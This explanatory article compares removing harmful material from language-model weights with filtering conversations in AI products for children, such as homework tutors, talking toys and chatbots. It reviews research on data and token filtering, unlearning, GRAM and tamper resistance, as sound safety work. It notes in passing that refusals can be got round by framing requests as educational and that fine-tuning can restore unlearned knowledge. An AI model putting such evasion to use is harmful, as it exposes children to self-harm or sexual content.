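# Removing Material from Model Weights versus Filtering Outputs in AI Products for Children

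## What are the two ways of keeping harmful material from a child who uses AI?

Children use artificial intelligence through chatbots, which answer questions in ordinary language, and through products with a chatbot inside them, such as homework tutors, talking toys and companion apps. Each product runs on a language model, a program that produces text a piece at a time, based on patterns in a very large body of text collected largely from the internet. Little of that text was written for children, and it includes pornography, racist abuse and descriptions of self-harm, most of which adults may lawfully read. Careless collection can also bring in child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to make or possess in the UK and the US.

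A company that offers an AI product to children can keep harmful material from them in two ways. It can use a model that was trained without the material or had it removed after training. Or it can leave the model unchanged and filter the conversation, blocking any harmful message or answer. The work on the model is finished before children use the product, while the filtering continues for as long as they use it.

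Many children already use AI chatbots. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, is based on a survey of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. Of the children who go online, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), a summary by an Irish online-safety educator. Among those users, 53% gave schoolwork as a reason and 9% gave company or someone to talk to; a child could give several reasons. A Bangla-language report on the survey by the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026) adds that 35% of the child users turned to a chatbot daily and 82% weekly, and that just over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had role-played with one. Among adults, 64% had recently used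 a chatbot. The survey records what children say they do and does not measure harm.

### How a model comes to know things

A language model is a network of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Training determines the weights, and the model's knowledge and abilities lie in them rather than in a list of facts that an engineer could read through and edit.

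*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of building a model. The company that trains the model, called the developer, first collects and cleans the data, and may remove some harmful content at this point. The next stage is pretraining, in which the model predicts how a passage continues, and software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make a better prediction more likely next time. Pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Afterwards, the weights hold grammar, arithmetic and the plots of novels, along with much of what the text contained about self-harm.

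A freshly pretrained model makes a poor assistant, so the developer fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of data. People or software rate the model's answers, and the training rewards the better ones. Fine-tuning shapes how the model talks to users, and most developers also use it to train the model to decline certain requests.

Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few makers of children's products could afford. These suppliers build their products on a model that another company developed, and often they cannot change its weights. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. A supplier can influence the system much more than the model.

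### The safeguards between question and answer

When a child types a question, the product's software adds the supplier's standing instructions (the system prompt), such as "act as a patient tutor for primary-school pupils", and sends the whole text to the model. The model uses its weights to produce an answer piece by piece, and the weights don't change in the process. A company can place a safeguard at any point on this path, or much earlier, during training.

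In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) sort such safeguards into three levels: data, learning and system. The table groups the measures most relevant to a children's product by these levels.

| Safeguard | Level | When it acts | Does the knowledge stay in the weights? | Does a separate program check the conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Data | Before training | No, if the filtering caught nearly all of it | No |
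| Knowledge localisation | Learning | During pretraining, with a deletion afterwards | The aim is that it goes | No |
| Unlearning | Learning | After pretraining | The aim is that it goes, but traces can remain | No |
| Refusal training | Learning | During fine-tuning | Yes | No |
| System prompt | System | In every exchange | Yes | No |
| Input filter | System | Before the model receives the message | Yes | Yes |
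| Output filter | System | Before the child receives the answer | Yes | Yes |

Weight-level removal is any method meant to leave a model's weights without a given piece of knowledge or ability. One such method, data filtering, takes the unwanted material out of the training data before the model can learn from it. Another, knowledge localisation, trains the model so that one kind of knowledge collects in a part of the weights that the developer can delete. A third, unlearning, changes an already trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned something.

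Removal often falls short. Data filtering works only if the developer finds almost every text that teaches the unwanted thing, and Siddiqui and colleagues cite evidence that supposedly unlearned knowledge can come back. Researchers measure how well removal lasts by tamper resistance, the amount of further training it takes to restore a removed ability. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a study of medical knowledge, reports that retraining undoes unlearning quickly but takes longer to undo data filtering. A child typing into a tutor cannot retrain the model, so this finding matters for children's products mainly when people outside the company can get the weights.

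A runtime filter is software that checks a user's message or a model's answer while the product is in use, and can block or rewrite it. It is usually a classifier, a second model that only sorts text into categories such as "self-harm" or "harmless". Because the classifier works with probabilities, it sometimes lets harmful content through (a missed block) or stops something harmless (a false block). Checking can also delay every answer slightly.

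Refusal training resembles both approaches, but it neither removes knowledge nor adds a separate check. It changes the weights, as unlearning does, and the user sees a refused request, as with a filter. Siddiqui and colleagues class it as suppression because the model learns to refuse certain requests but keeps the knowledge needed to answer them, which a differently worded request can bring out. The same network holds the answer and produces the refusal, so refusal training adds nothing to block the answer if the refusal fails.

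### One question to a homework tutor

Suppose a small company sells a homework tutor for nine-year-olds that it built on a large developer's model. One evening, a girl working on fractions asks the tutor about a method of self-harm she heard of at school. Without any safeguards, the tutor would answer this question as helpfully as any other.

If the developer has removed this knowledge from the weights, the girl still gets a reply, because a language model produces text in response to almost anything. The reply cannot draw on the removed details. It may be vague, or it may be wrong, since models do make things up. If the rest of the training was good, it may be kind and suggest that she talk to a grown-up. To her it looks like any other message from the tutor. No adult finds out, because nothing in the product detected that a nine-year-old asked about hurting herself. The supplier had little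 say in this beyond choosing which developer's model to use. Removal also affects only what was in the weights, so the model can still receive the material if the tutor can search the web or if the girl pastes in something a friend sent her.

With refusal training, the girl probably sees a polite refusal, perhaps with a helpline number or advice to tell a parent. That may be a better reply than the vague one. But Siddiqui and colleagues point out that people get round refusals by presenting harmful requests as educational. Nearly every request to a homework tutor is educational. A child who adds that her question is for a health project may be telling the truth, and may get the answer. Here too, no adult hears of it unless the supplier has built a separate system to tell one.

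An input filter stops the question before it reaches the tutor's model. The supplier then decides whether the girl sees a fixed message, a helpline number, or very little. Skill Struck's *What Happens When a Student Is Flagged for Self-Harm or Violent Language* describes one school product, Chat for Schools, which does not respond on that topic but lets the pupil keep using the account for other things. Teachers or administrators get an alert if the school has turned on email notifications.

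She may also have misspelled the word or used slang that the classifier does not recognise. The question then reaches the model, but an output filter can still check the answer. An answer that describes a method in plain English is easier to classify than a nine-year-old's misspelled question. If the filter blocks it, the girl waits a moment longer and sees the supplier's message instead.

When a filter blocks a message, it records the time and the account. The supplier can pass that record on to somebody, since blocking a message does not by itself bring help to a child. The closest real counterpart to the tutor is Khanmigo, from the education charity Khan Academy. Its moderation system combines language models, other technology and human review, and references to self-harm can trigger it, according to Khan Academy's *Why did Khanmigo flag my conversation?*. According to another version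 of that help page, the technology that reviews the conversations comes from OpenAI, so Khan Academy has bought in its filter as well.

Which adult is alerted to a flagged conversation depends on how the child got the account. According to Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?*, a parent who arranged the access gets an email and a notification in the product. If a school district arranged it, the alert goes to the teacher who set the assignment or, outside an assignment, to the child's primary class teachers, but not to co-teachers. Administrators get emails only for more severe flags, and only if the district has asked for them. A parent whose account is linked to a school account gets no alert but can find the flagged conversation in the chat history. If the girl's school had supplied the tutor on these terms, an alert about her question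 would go to a teacher's inbox that evening, even though her parents were in the next room. Another school tool, Flint, emails the school's moderators as soon as a pupil sends a message related to self-harm, even if the pupil then deletes the session.

The filter's errors also affect the alerts it triggers. If it misses harmful material, no email goes out, and if it blocks a harmless question, such as how *Romeo and Juliet* ends, a teacher may get an email about the pupil who asked. Khan Academy acknowledges that its system, which prioritizes safety, sometimes flags appropriate content.

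A company can combine these approaches. Siddiqui and colleagues argue for using all three levels together because each fails in different ways. The tutor could run on a model with filtered training data and refusal training, with filters on both its inputs and outputs. Whether a company can do this depends a good deal on who controls the weights.

### Three products, and who controls the weights

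The homework tutor calls its model over the internet. The supplier sends text and gets text back, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The supplier can write the system prompt, add filters, arrange alerts, and change to another developer. It cannot filter the training data of an existing model, and it can apply unlearning only if the developer does the work or gives it the means. Before signing a contract, the supplier can ask the developer about weight-level removal.

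A talking toy that runs a model on its own chip is a different case. Its maker most likely began with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The maker can fine-tune that model or try unlearning on it, but can't change the data someone else chose for pretraining. Without a connection, any filter has to run on the toy itself, and no alert can reach a parent. The customer also receives the weights inside the toy. Siddiqui and colleagues observe that whoever runs an open-weight model can alter or bypass any part of the system around it, and they consider control of the training data the most robust defence in that setting. A nine-year-old is unlikely to retrain the toy, but an older sibling with a laptop might if the maker has left the weights accessible.

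When a general chatbot offers teenage accounts, the same company is both developer and supplier, and it controls everything from the training data to the output filter. But the same weights usually serve adults too. A nurse or a worried parent may have good reason to ask the same question as the tutor's nine-year-old, and removing knowledge from the weights removes it for them as well. The company can train and run a second model for young users, or it can keep one model and filter teenage accounts more strictly. Stricter filtering works only if the company knows which accounts belong to teenagers, so it depends on age assurance, which means checking or estimating a user's age.

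Many users are too young even for a teenage account, since the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. In a survey of 1,211 young Americans, nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds and more than a third of the nine-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). If the company relies on the date of birth typed at sign-up, a nine-year-old who claims to be twenty gets an adult's filter settings.

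## How is material kept out of, or taken out of, a model's weights?

Removing material from a model's weights is attractive to a company that can't be sure who its users are, because a false date of birth can change a filter's settings but can't add knowledge to the weights. There are four methods. Two filter the training data, one by dropping whole documents and the other by dropping only the offending words and phrases. The other two are knowledge localisation and unlearning.

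Researchers who tested these methods were mostly concerned with weapons. They removed weapons science, medicine, biology, the Spanish language and some story topics, but did not try to remove pornography or instructions for self-harm. Their results show how well the techniques work in general, and anyone building a children's product has to judge how far each result applies to it.

Most of the studies score a model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. Training lowers the loss. If removal has worked, the loss is high on the unwanted material, as if the model had been trained on hardly any of it, and unchanged on everything else.

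### Filtering whole documents

The developer uses a definition and some examples of the unwanted material to build a classifier, which scores every document in the training data for harmfulness. The developer then picks a threshold, removes the documents that score above it, and trains the model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold removes more harmful documents but also more harmless ones. Filtering can work because some kinds of data contribute far more than others to a dangerous ability, as Bengio and colleagues note.

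In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they generated some. A Claude model answered harmless chemistry and biology exam questions, and a version that does not refuse requests answered questions about weapons.

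They then compared six classifiers. The cheapest looked for names from a list. The best was a large model that judged each document against a written definition of harm, and it reached an F1 score of 0.96 on the generated documents. (F1 is 1 when a classifier makes no mistakes, and falls when it misses harmful documents or flags harmless ones.) A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94. Running the large model over the whole training set would have cost too much, so they used the smaller one.

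The researchers also combined the two, using the large model as a second step. When they filtered real training data this way, the resulting model had slightly more weapons knowledge than one trained with no filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the generated ones, and that a written definition misses distinctions a classifier learns from examples. "Encourages self-harm" and "sexualises children" are no easier to define than weapons information, so a developer filtering for a children's product should expect the same problem and test its classifier on real pages.

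To measure the effect of filtering, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered documents. On multiple-choice questions about weapons-related science, where guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model got 33.7% right and the filtered one 30.8%. The 33% relative drop they report is the difference between scoring 8.7 points above chance and 5.8 points above it. The filtered model therefore had two-thirds as much measurable knowledge as the unfiltered model, which itself had little.

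The filtered model was not significantly worse at prose, computer code or general knowledge. Results in mathematics were too noisy to conclude much from. A stricter threshold mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology, because they are closest to the weapons material. A filter against pornography would probably harm sex education in the same way, and a filter against self-harm would probably harm the pages that tell a worried friend what to do.

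This method depends on accurate labels, because the model learns from every harmful document the classifier misses and loses some general ability for every harmless one it flags. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that training sets are so large that developers resort to keyword lists, simple rules and small classifiers. It cites a hazardous-biology classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* study of filtering, which found 98% of the target documents. More than half of what that classifier flagged was harmless, and filtering with it removed over 8% of the training data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds the difficulties of the internet's many languages and the cultural biases of content moderation, both of which directly affect products for children around the world.

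### Filtering words and phrases

A document filter has to keep or discard an entire adventure novel because of one explicit scene. Token filtering can cut the scene and keep the novel. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes.)

Models learn even from short passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes an early example, in which the language model GPT-2 picked up some basic French because a few of its English training documents happened to contain a French sentence or phrase.

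In their experiments, Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge and tried to keep biology. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, which ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show any truly dangerous ability. Labels for individual tokens are rare, so they made their own. They found features inside an existing model that respond to medical text, and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They extended each label to neighbouring words, to cover "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They then used these labels to train a small classifier that takes in the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" can be a medical or a computing term.

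The researchers then ran the classifier over the training data and tried two ways of handling the tokens it flagged. With loss masking, a flagged token stays in the model's input as context, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a blank placeholder, so it never appears in the model's input.

In the study's largest models, removal produced a 7,000-fold slowdown in compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. An ordinary model trained on unfiltered text needed only about one seven-thousandth of the filtered model's compute to predict medical articles as well as the filtered model did at the end of its training. With document filtering, the slowdown was around 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging, since commercial models are far larger than these.

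The number measures how well a model predicts medical text, so it does not mean that a filtered model is 7,000 times safer. On questions from Indian and American medical exams, the filtered models scored at about the level of random guessing. Their scores held steady in the humanities and in sciences other than biology and medicine, and fell slightly in biology.

The filtered models also answered questions in their own words. When Rathi and Radford asked them common health questions, the models gave correct answers at most a tenth as often as an unfiltered model, but they kept answering. One answer was that a red eye can be caused by a red eye. Another, fluently worded, was that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease, which would be worse for a child with chapped lips than a refusal.

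After the researchers trained their models to decline medical questions, the models with token removal declined them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

This may not carry over to bullying or racist abuse. Earlier researchers found that reducing the amount of toxic text in training makes models worse at recognising it, and so harder to train to respond well. Rathi and Radford think the two findings are compatible. A model can learn to refuse medical questions by telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones, but abuse mostly consists of familiar words used cruelly. If a developer filters all cruel text out of the training data, the resulting tutor may not recognise when a child is being abused.

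Rathi and Radford also flipped some labels at random to test the effect of labeling errors. Even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and their best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. A developer can make up for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold and cutting more text. A big enough model will still learn most of the harmless knowledge from what remains, but the heavier cutting lowers its performance in all areas. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents did only slightly worse as token filters, so a developer with pages already marked "pornographic" would not have to mark every word.

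### Steering knowledge into a removable part

Both kinds of filtering depend on finding the unwanted text before training. Knowledge localisation lets the model train on that text but controls which weights store what it learns from it.

The gradient is the set of adjustments, one for each weight, that training makes after a prediction. A developer can mask the gradient by setting the adjustments for chosen weights to zero, so those weights stay the same while the others change. If virology text can change only one small block of weights, knowledge of virology builds up in that block, and the developer can delete the block after training.

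Shilov and colleagues built a version of this called selective gradient masking. They reserved a small share of each layer of the network for the unwanted subject and sorted the training text into three groups:

- Text that the classifier confidently labels as unwanted changes only the reserved weights.
- Text that it confidently labels as harmless trains the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that the rest learns to manage without them.
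- Text with no confident label trains the whole network in the normal way.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method is most useful for the third group. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes those weights too, without any masking. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it by training models on short stories in English and Spanish, then removing the Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If a data filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. This leakage shrank as the models grew, though the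 largest had only 64 million weights.

This made the model worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English at the end of training was about as good as that of a model trained on filtered data after 80% of its training. Spanish is also easy to remove because few of its words appear in English text, whereas unkind messages between children share nearly all their words with kind ones.

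In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained a model of 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and used selective gradient masking to remove biology. They relied on Wikipedia's own automatic topic labels, including any errors. For comparison, they trained two models on filtered data, one without the biology articles and another that also lacked medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Selective gradient masking removed more biology than either filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the stricter one. It reduced general knowledge by about as much as training with 5% or 6% less compute would have.

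Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea from one removable block to several. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), comes from the research company AE Studio, working with Anthropic. It adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the output of this part of a layer is

output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + m₃ · module₃(x) + m₄ · module₄(x)

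where x is the signal that enters the layer, "core" is the general-purpose part, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four switches give 16 combinations, so the developer trains one model and can run it in 16 configurations. To get the same choice by filtering data, it would have to train 16 models.

Text on a sensitive subject always trains that subject's module. It sometimes trains the core as well, because a module that does all the learning alone is less competent. The developer sets how often sensitive text trains the core. In the test on real scientific text, it did so half the time.

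Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on two million computer-generated children's stories in 48 topic categories. They made four of the categories removable and trained a model of 26 million weights, which they scored by a compute ratio. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts a kind of story as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.6 means it predicts them as well as that ordinary model did after 60% of its training. With the module for alien encounters on, the ratio for those stories was 0.99. With the module for stories about a deadline off, the ratio for those stories was 0.61. A model trained with the deadline stories filtered out scored 0.65, so deleting the module worked about as well as filtering. On the remaining 44 topics, GRAM scored 0.94 and filtering scored 0.96.

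The 0.61 figure means that a model trained without deadline stories can still predict them quite well, because it can learn most of what it needs from other stories. Roland and colleagues suspect that general language skill accounts for much of what such small models learn about any subject, and that the gap widens as models grow. Their later results fit this. The finding is a concern for children's products because some harmful writing for children differs from other stories only in what happens, so a model may still be quite able to write it after the topic is deleted.

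In the next test, Roland and colleagues used a model with 800 million weights and four modules, which held virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. They tested the model with all the modules off, with each one on alone, and with all four on. It did nearly as well on general text as an ordinary model and matched separately filtered models in what it kept and lost. Training five filtered models took five times the compute.

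When half the labels were hidden, filtering left the unwanted subjects at a ratio of 0.85, because the unlabelled material went straight into training. GRAM held them to 0.60. A simpler method, which trains small add-ons for a model that has learned only from the general data, did about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete. With half of them hidden, it did no better than filtering. It also performed worse when several add-ons were on at once. A developer of children's products is likely to be short of good labels too, which is the best argument for GRAM over simpler methods.

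The researchers repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the performance gap between retained and removed subjects was wider in larger models.

GRAM could also suit a general chatbot with teenage accounts. A company could put sexual material in a module, leave it on for adults and switch it off for teenagers. This approach would still depend on age assurance, and nobody has shown that sexual material separates as neatly as virology. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and may never do so. The scores measure how well a model predicts text, not how it behaves when someone asks it a question. Roland and colleagues also do not know how later fine-tuning affects the separation. Every chatbot that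 a child uses has been fine-tuned, so for now this is the largest gap between their results and a product.

### Unlearning in a finished model

Of the four methods, only unlearning works on a finished model, so it is the only one the maker of the talking toy can use.

The developer gathers a forget set, which holds examples of the unwanted material, and a retain set of ordinary text. It then trains the model a little further to lower this quantity:

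total = (loss on the retain set) − λ × (loss on the forget set)

The minus sign reverses normal training on the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting that material. The first term preserves its other abilities, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the forgetting. Other methods keep this two-part structure but treat the forget set differently. RMU, a widely used method, scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes the unwanted material. MaxEnt, which Roland and colleagues tested, trains the model to treat all possible next words as equally likely.

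Unlearning seems mainly to suppress knowledge rather than remove it, because a little further training brings most of it back. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, models that had been through RMU predicted medical text much worse than models trained on filtered data, but a few steps of training on medical text restored most of the ability. Shilov and colleagues saw the same with biology, where RMU was undone in 50 training steps and selective gradient masking in 350. Roland and colleagues found that a small amount of fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt. A model can't relearn a subject that quickly from so few examples unless most of the knowledge is still in its weights.

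Suppliers, unlike children, retrain models, and retraining can undo unlearning. Shilov and colleagues cite research in which ordinary fine-tuning on an unrelated task brought back supposedly forgotten information, and other research in which rephrasing a question was enough to recover it. A toy maker might unlearn sexual content from an open-weight model, then accidentally bring some of it back by fine-tuning the model to talk like a friendly dinosaur. It would have to test the toy after the last round of training, with questions in a child's own words.

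The damage to general ability depends on the method and how aggressively the developer applies it. One reason Chen and colleagues give for preferring to filter the training data is that it is hard to remove harmful knowledge with existing methods without also harming useful skills.

Labels matter less here, since the developer needs only two collections of examples rather than a label for every document in the training data. Mistakes in those collections still affect the result. If pages of sex education end up in the forget set, the model gets worse at sex education, and if a kind of harmful material is missing from it, the model may keep that kind. Shilov and colleagues describe a method that copes better with such mistakes. It moves a finished model's unwanted knowledge into newly added units, which the developer can then remove, and it still worked when the developer had identified only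 half of the harmful examples.

### What developers do now

Of the four methods, data filtering is the one that developers report using in released models. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety. Their paper and the one by Shilov and colleagues together cite OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. In documentation for an open-weight model, quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI reported filtering its data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". In *Deep Ignorance*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI complained that no developer that reported filtering had described its method, how much it removed, or what difference that made. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that companies keep quiet about their training data for competitive reasons and out of concern over copyright.

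The example closest to a children's product is Beam, the first open-weight model from the American company Reflection, released in November 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists "not safe for work" content, meaning pornography and similar material, among the things the company filtered out before training. The company also removed sensitive personal information. The account of this filtering gives no figures for how much material was removed or what the model can no longer do, and Reflection is still planning detection tailored to individual harms. Reflection then also trained the model to refuse harmful requests. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones, but these figures reflect everything Reflection did, so they don't show how much the filtering contributed.

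Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published a comparison. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's explanation that it had taught the model this ability unintentionally, through security material scattered in its general data and security exercises in a later stage of training, where the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general programming material.

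Moonshot then tested two versions of the model in-house on finding and exploiting flaws in real software. The version with nothing removed solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). So the removal lowered the score by about a tenth, and the released model was still far better at breaking into software than its predecessor. Moonshot's goal was modest. It wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

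Two things probably explain why the effect was so small. Breaking into software depends largely on programming skill, and Moonshot kept the programming material. K3.1 Pro also seems to share its base model with K3, in which case Moonshot made the cuts after the model had done most of its learning.

The first reason matters most for children's products, because a model can assemble some harmful things from harmless parts. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports the same of image generators. Even when the filter found no unsafe pictures in their training data, the generators still produced some by combining elements of safe ones, and later fine-tuning undid part of the benefit of filtering. Similarly, a model can learn everything it needs to write a cruel message to a classmate from ordinary conversation. Filtering has a better chance against a specific method of self-harm, because that is a piece of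 information, more like the medical facts that Rathi and Radford removed.

Shared tools for the most serious material are still at the planning stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters for removing CSAM from training data as a priority. It also calls for reliable ways to remove a model's ability to "nudify", or produce a fake nude image of a real person, that still work after someone fine-tunes an openly released model.

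## Which harms to children can removal prevent?

Developers can remove only what they can separate from the rest of what a model learns. Removal can therefore do far more about harms that depend on specific facts than about harms that require only ordinary language. For example, developers can look for the pages that describe methods of self-harm. A companion app, however, needs only ordinary affectionate English to tell a lonely 13-year-old that it misses her whenever she logs off.

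| Harm | What the model needs | Can a developer take that out separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of self-harm, drug recipes | Particular facts | Often, if the facts are specialised and few texts contain them |
| Pornography, gore | Examples of that kind of content | Partly, with some loss of neighbouring material |
| Sexual images of children | Two lawful things that it can combine | Only by removing one of the two |
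| Romantic role-play, flattery, fostering dependence | Ordinary language | No |

### Why removal gives no guarantee

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that removing something from the training data cannot guarantee that a model will never produce it. Models are useful because they generalise, producing sentences and pictures that were not in their training data. Even if a developer deletes every page that contains a certain phone number, the model still learns what phone numbers look like and may produce that one. Similarly, CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures licensed for reuse, can draw something very close to Mickey Mouse. Its training data contained no unlicensed Disney artwork, but it did include personal photographs from places like Disney World.

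The developer has to decide how much related material to remove. If it removes only the obvious examples, the model may reproduce the unwanted content from what remains. To be sure of preventing pictures of Spider-Man, the developer might have to remove comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this point mathematically. The mutual information I(D; Θ) measures how much the trained weights Θ reveal about the harmful texts D. If a filter catches every harmful text, the model never trains on D, and I(D; Θ) = 0. But this means only that the weights hold no trace of those particular texts. The safe texts may still have taught the model much of what the harmful task requires.

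The argument rules out a guarantee, but Bogen and colleagues accept that removal can make an output less likely. That may be a substantial benefit for a nine-year-old who isn't trying to get around the safeguards in her AI homework tutor. The size of the reduction depends on the harm.

### Instructions and recipes

Removal is most likely to work on factual knowledge. EleutherAI's researchers noticed that filtering training data worked well against hazardous biology but poorly in other people's experiments with toxic text. They speculate that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a model that never sees those documents lacks it. A propensity, such as rudeness or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge, they suggest, and can emerge from almost anything. Drawing on a wider set of studies, Bengio and colleagues similarly find that filtering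 seems to limit broad domains of knowledge better than narrow behaviours.

A drug recipe fits the description fairly well, since it depends on specialised chemistry that most web pages never mention. But a homework tutor must retain school chemistry, and Bogen and colleagues point out that someone can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a secondary-school syllabus. The small models in the filtering experiments could not have worked out much from that syllabus. A leading model of late 2026 reasons far better, so those experiments may make removal look more effective than it would be in a current product.

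Methods of self-harm are probably harder to remove than drug recipes. Some of the facts are specialised, but others appear in news stories, novels and safety warnings. A developer who removed all of them would also remove what an AI tutor needs to explain why a child should keep away from something dangerous. The realistic aim is to remove detailed instructions and accept that the model will keep a general understanding.

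EleutherAI also found that filtering training data did not by itself stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt, so a tutor that searches the web could still use hazardous information it finds.

### Pornography and gore

The best evidence on removing whole kinds of content comes from the image-generator experiments in *No Safe Dose*. The researchers trained the same generator several times, changing only the share of unsafe pictures in its training data. They gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them attempts to get unsafe images, and used a classifier to judge the results. The share of output judged unsafe was 16.6% with no unsafe training pictures, 20.6% with 1.2%, and 26.4% with 9.6%.

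Every version produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time on the 1,000 harmless prompts, which is roughly the classifier's error rate. This filtering would therefore make almost no measurable difference for a child who asks for a dragon, but it matters for a teenager who looks for something explicit.

Sexual content and nudity in the output followed the share of unsafe training pictures most closely. Violence also rose with that share, but hateful pictures and pictures of self-harm showed no clear relationship with it. The researchers suggest that a generator has to be trained on nudity to draw it well, whereas whether a scene is humiliating depends on how someone reads it. At the highest level of contamination, unsafe output rose by 9.8 percentage points, of which nudity, violence and sexual content together accounted for 6.0.

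Released products show a similar pattern. Across 17 open-weight image generators from October 2022 to early 2026, the rate of nudity stayed flat while the rate of self-harm imagery rose, as we would expect if developers filter for nudity and little else. The comparison is loose because the models differ in many other ways, but it supports filtering for pornography in a children's image generator and using another method for cruelty.

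Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on written pornography. Its distinctive vocabulary should make it easier to find than bullying. But a language model learns about bodies from medical texts and about desire from novels, so it could probably still write a clumsy explicit scene after a developer had removed every pornographic page.

### Sexual images of children

The child harmed by a sexual image is often someone other than the product's user, and may well be a classmate. One in eight teenagers personally knows someone targeted with fake nude pictures, according to Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse.

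Removing CSAM from the training data is necessary but not sufficient. A generator can reproduce images it was trained on, but one trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may also be able to combine them. A case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) calls the open-weight generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 a uniquely high risk. The model's training data included some CSAM, as well as explicit images of adults and innocent images of minors.

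Child-safety groups therefore advise developers to keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in training data. The main source of this advice is *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which Thorn wrote with the non-profit All Tech Is Human. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow its recommendations. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to this separation for its image, video and audio models. After reviewing the pledges' first year, Thorn reported that more companies still needed to address the problem of combining the two kinds of material. It also warned that filters built for adult pornography can miss CSAM, so detecting it requires specialised tools and expert review.

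In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested one way of following the advice, which is to remove images of children from the training data. They filtered out children rather than sexual content because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit".

The researchers began by comparing more than 20 methods of finding children in collections of captioned pictures. Some methods searched the captions for words such as "toddler", some estimated ages from faces, and some asked an AI model whether the picture showed a child. Drawings and partial views of a child counted as child images. The best method combined picture and caption. It found 93.9% of the child images in a hand-labelled sample, but also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without a child. Commercial training sets hold billions of pictures,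 so a filter that misses 6% of child images would leave millions of them in place.

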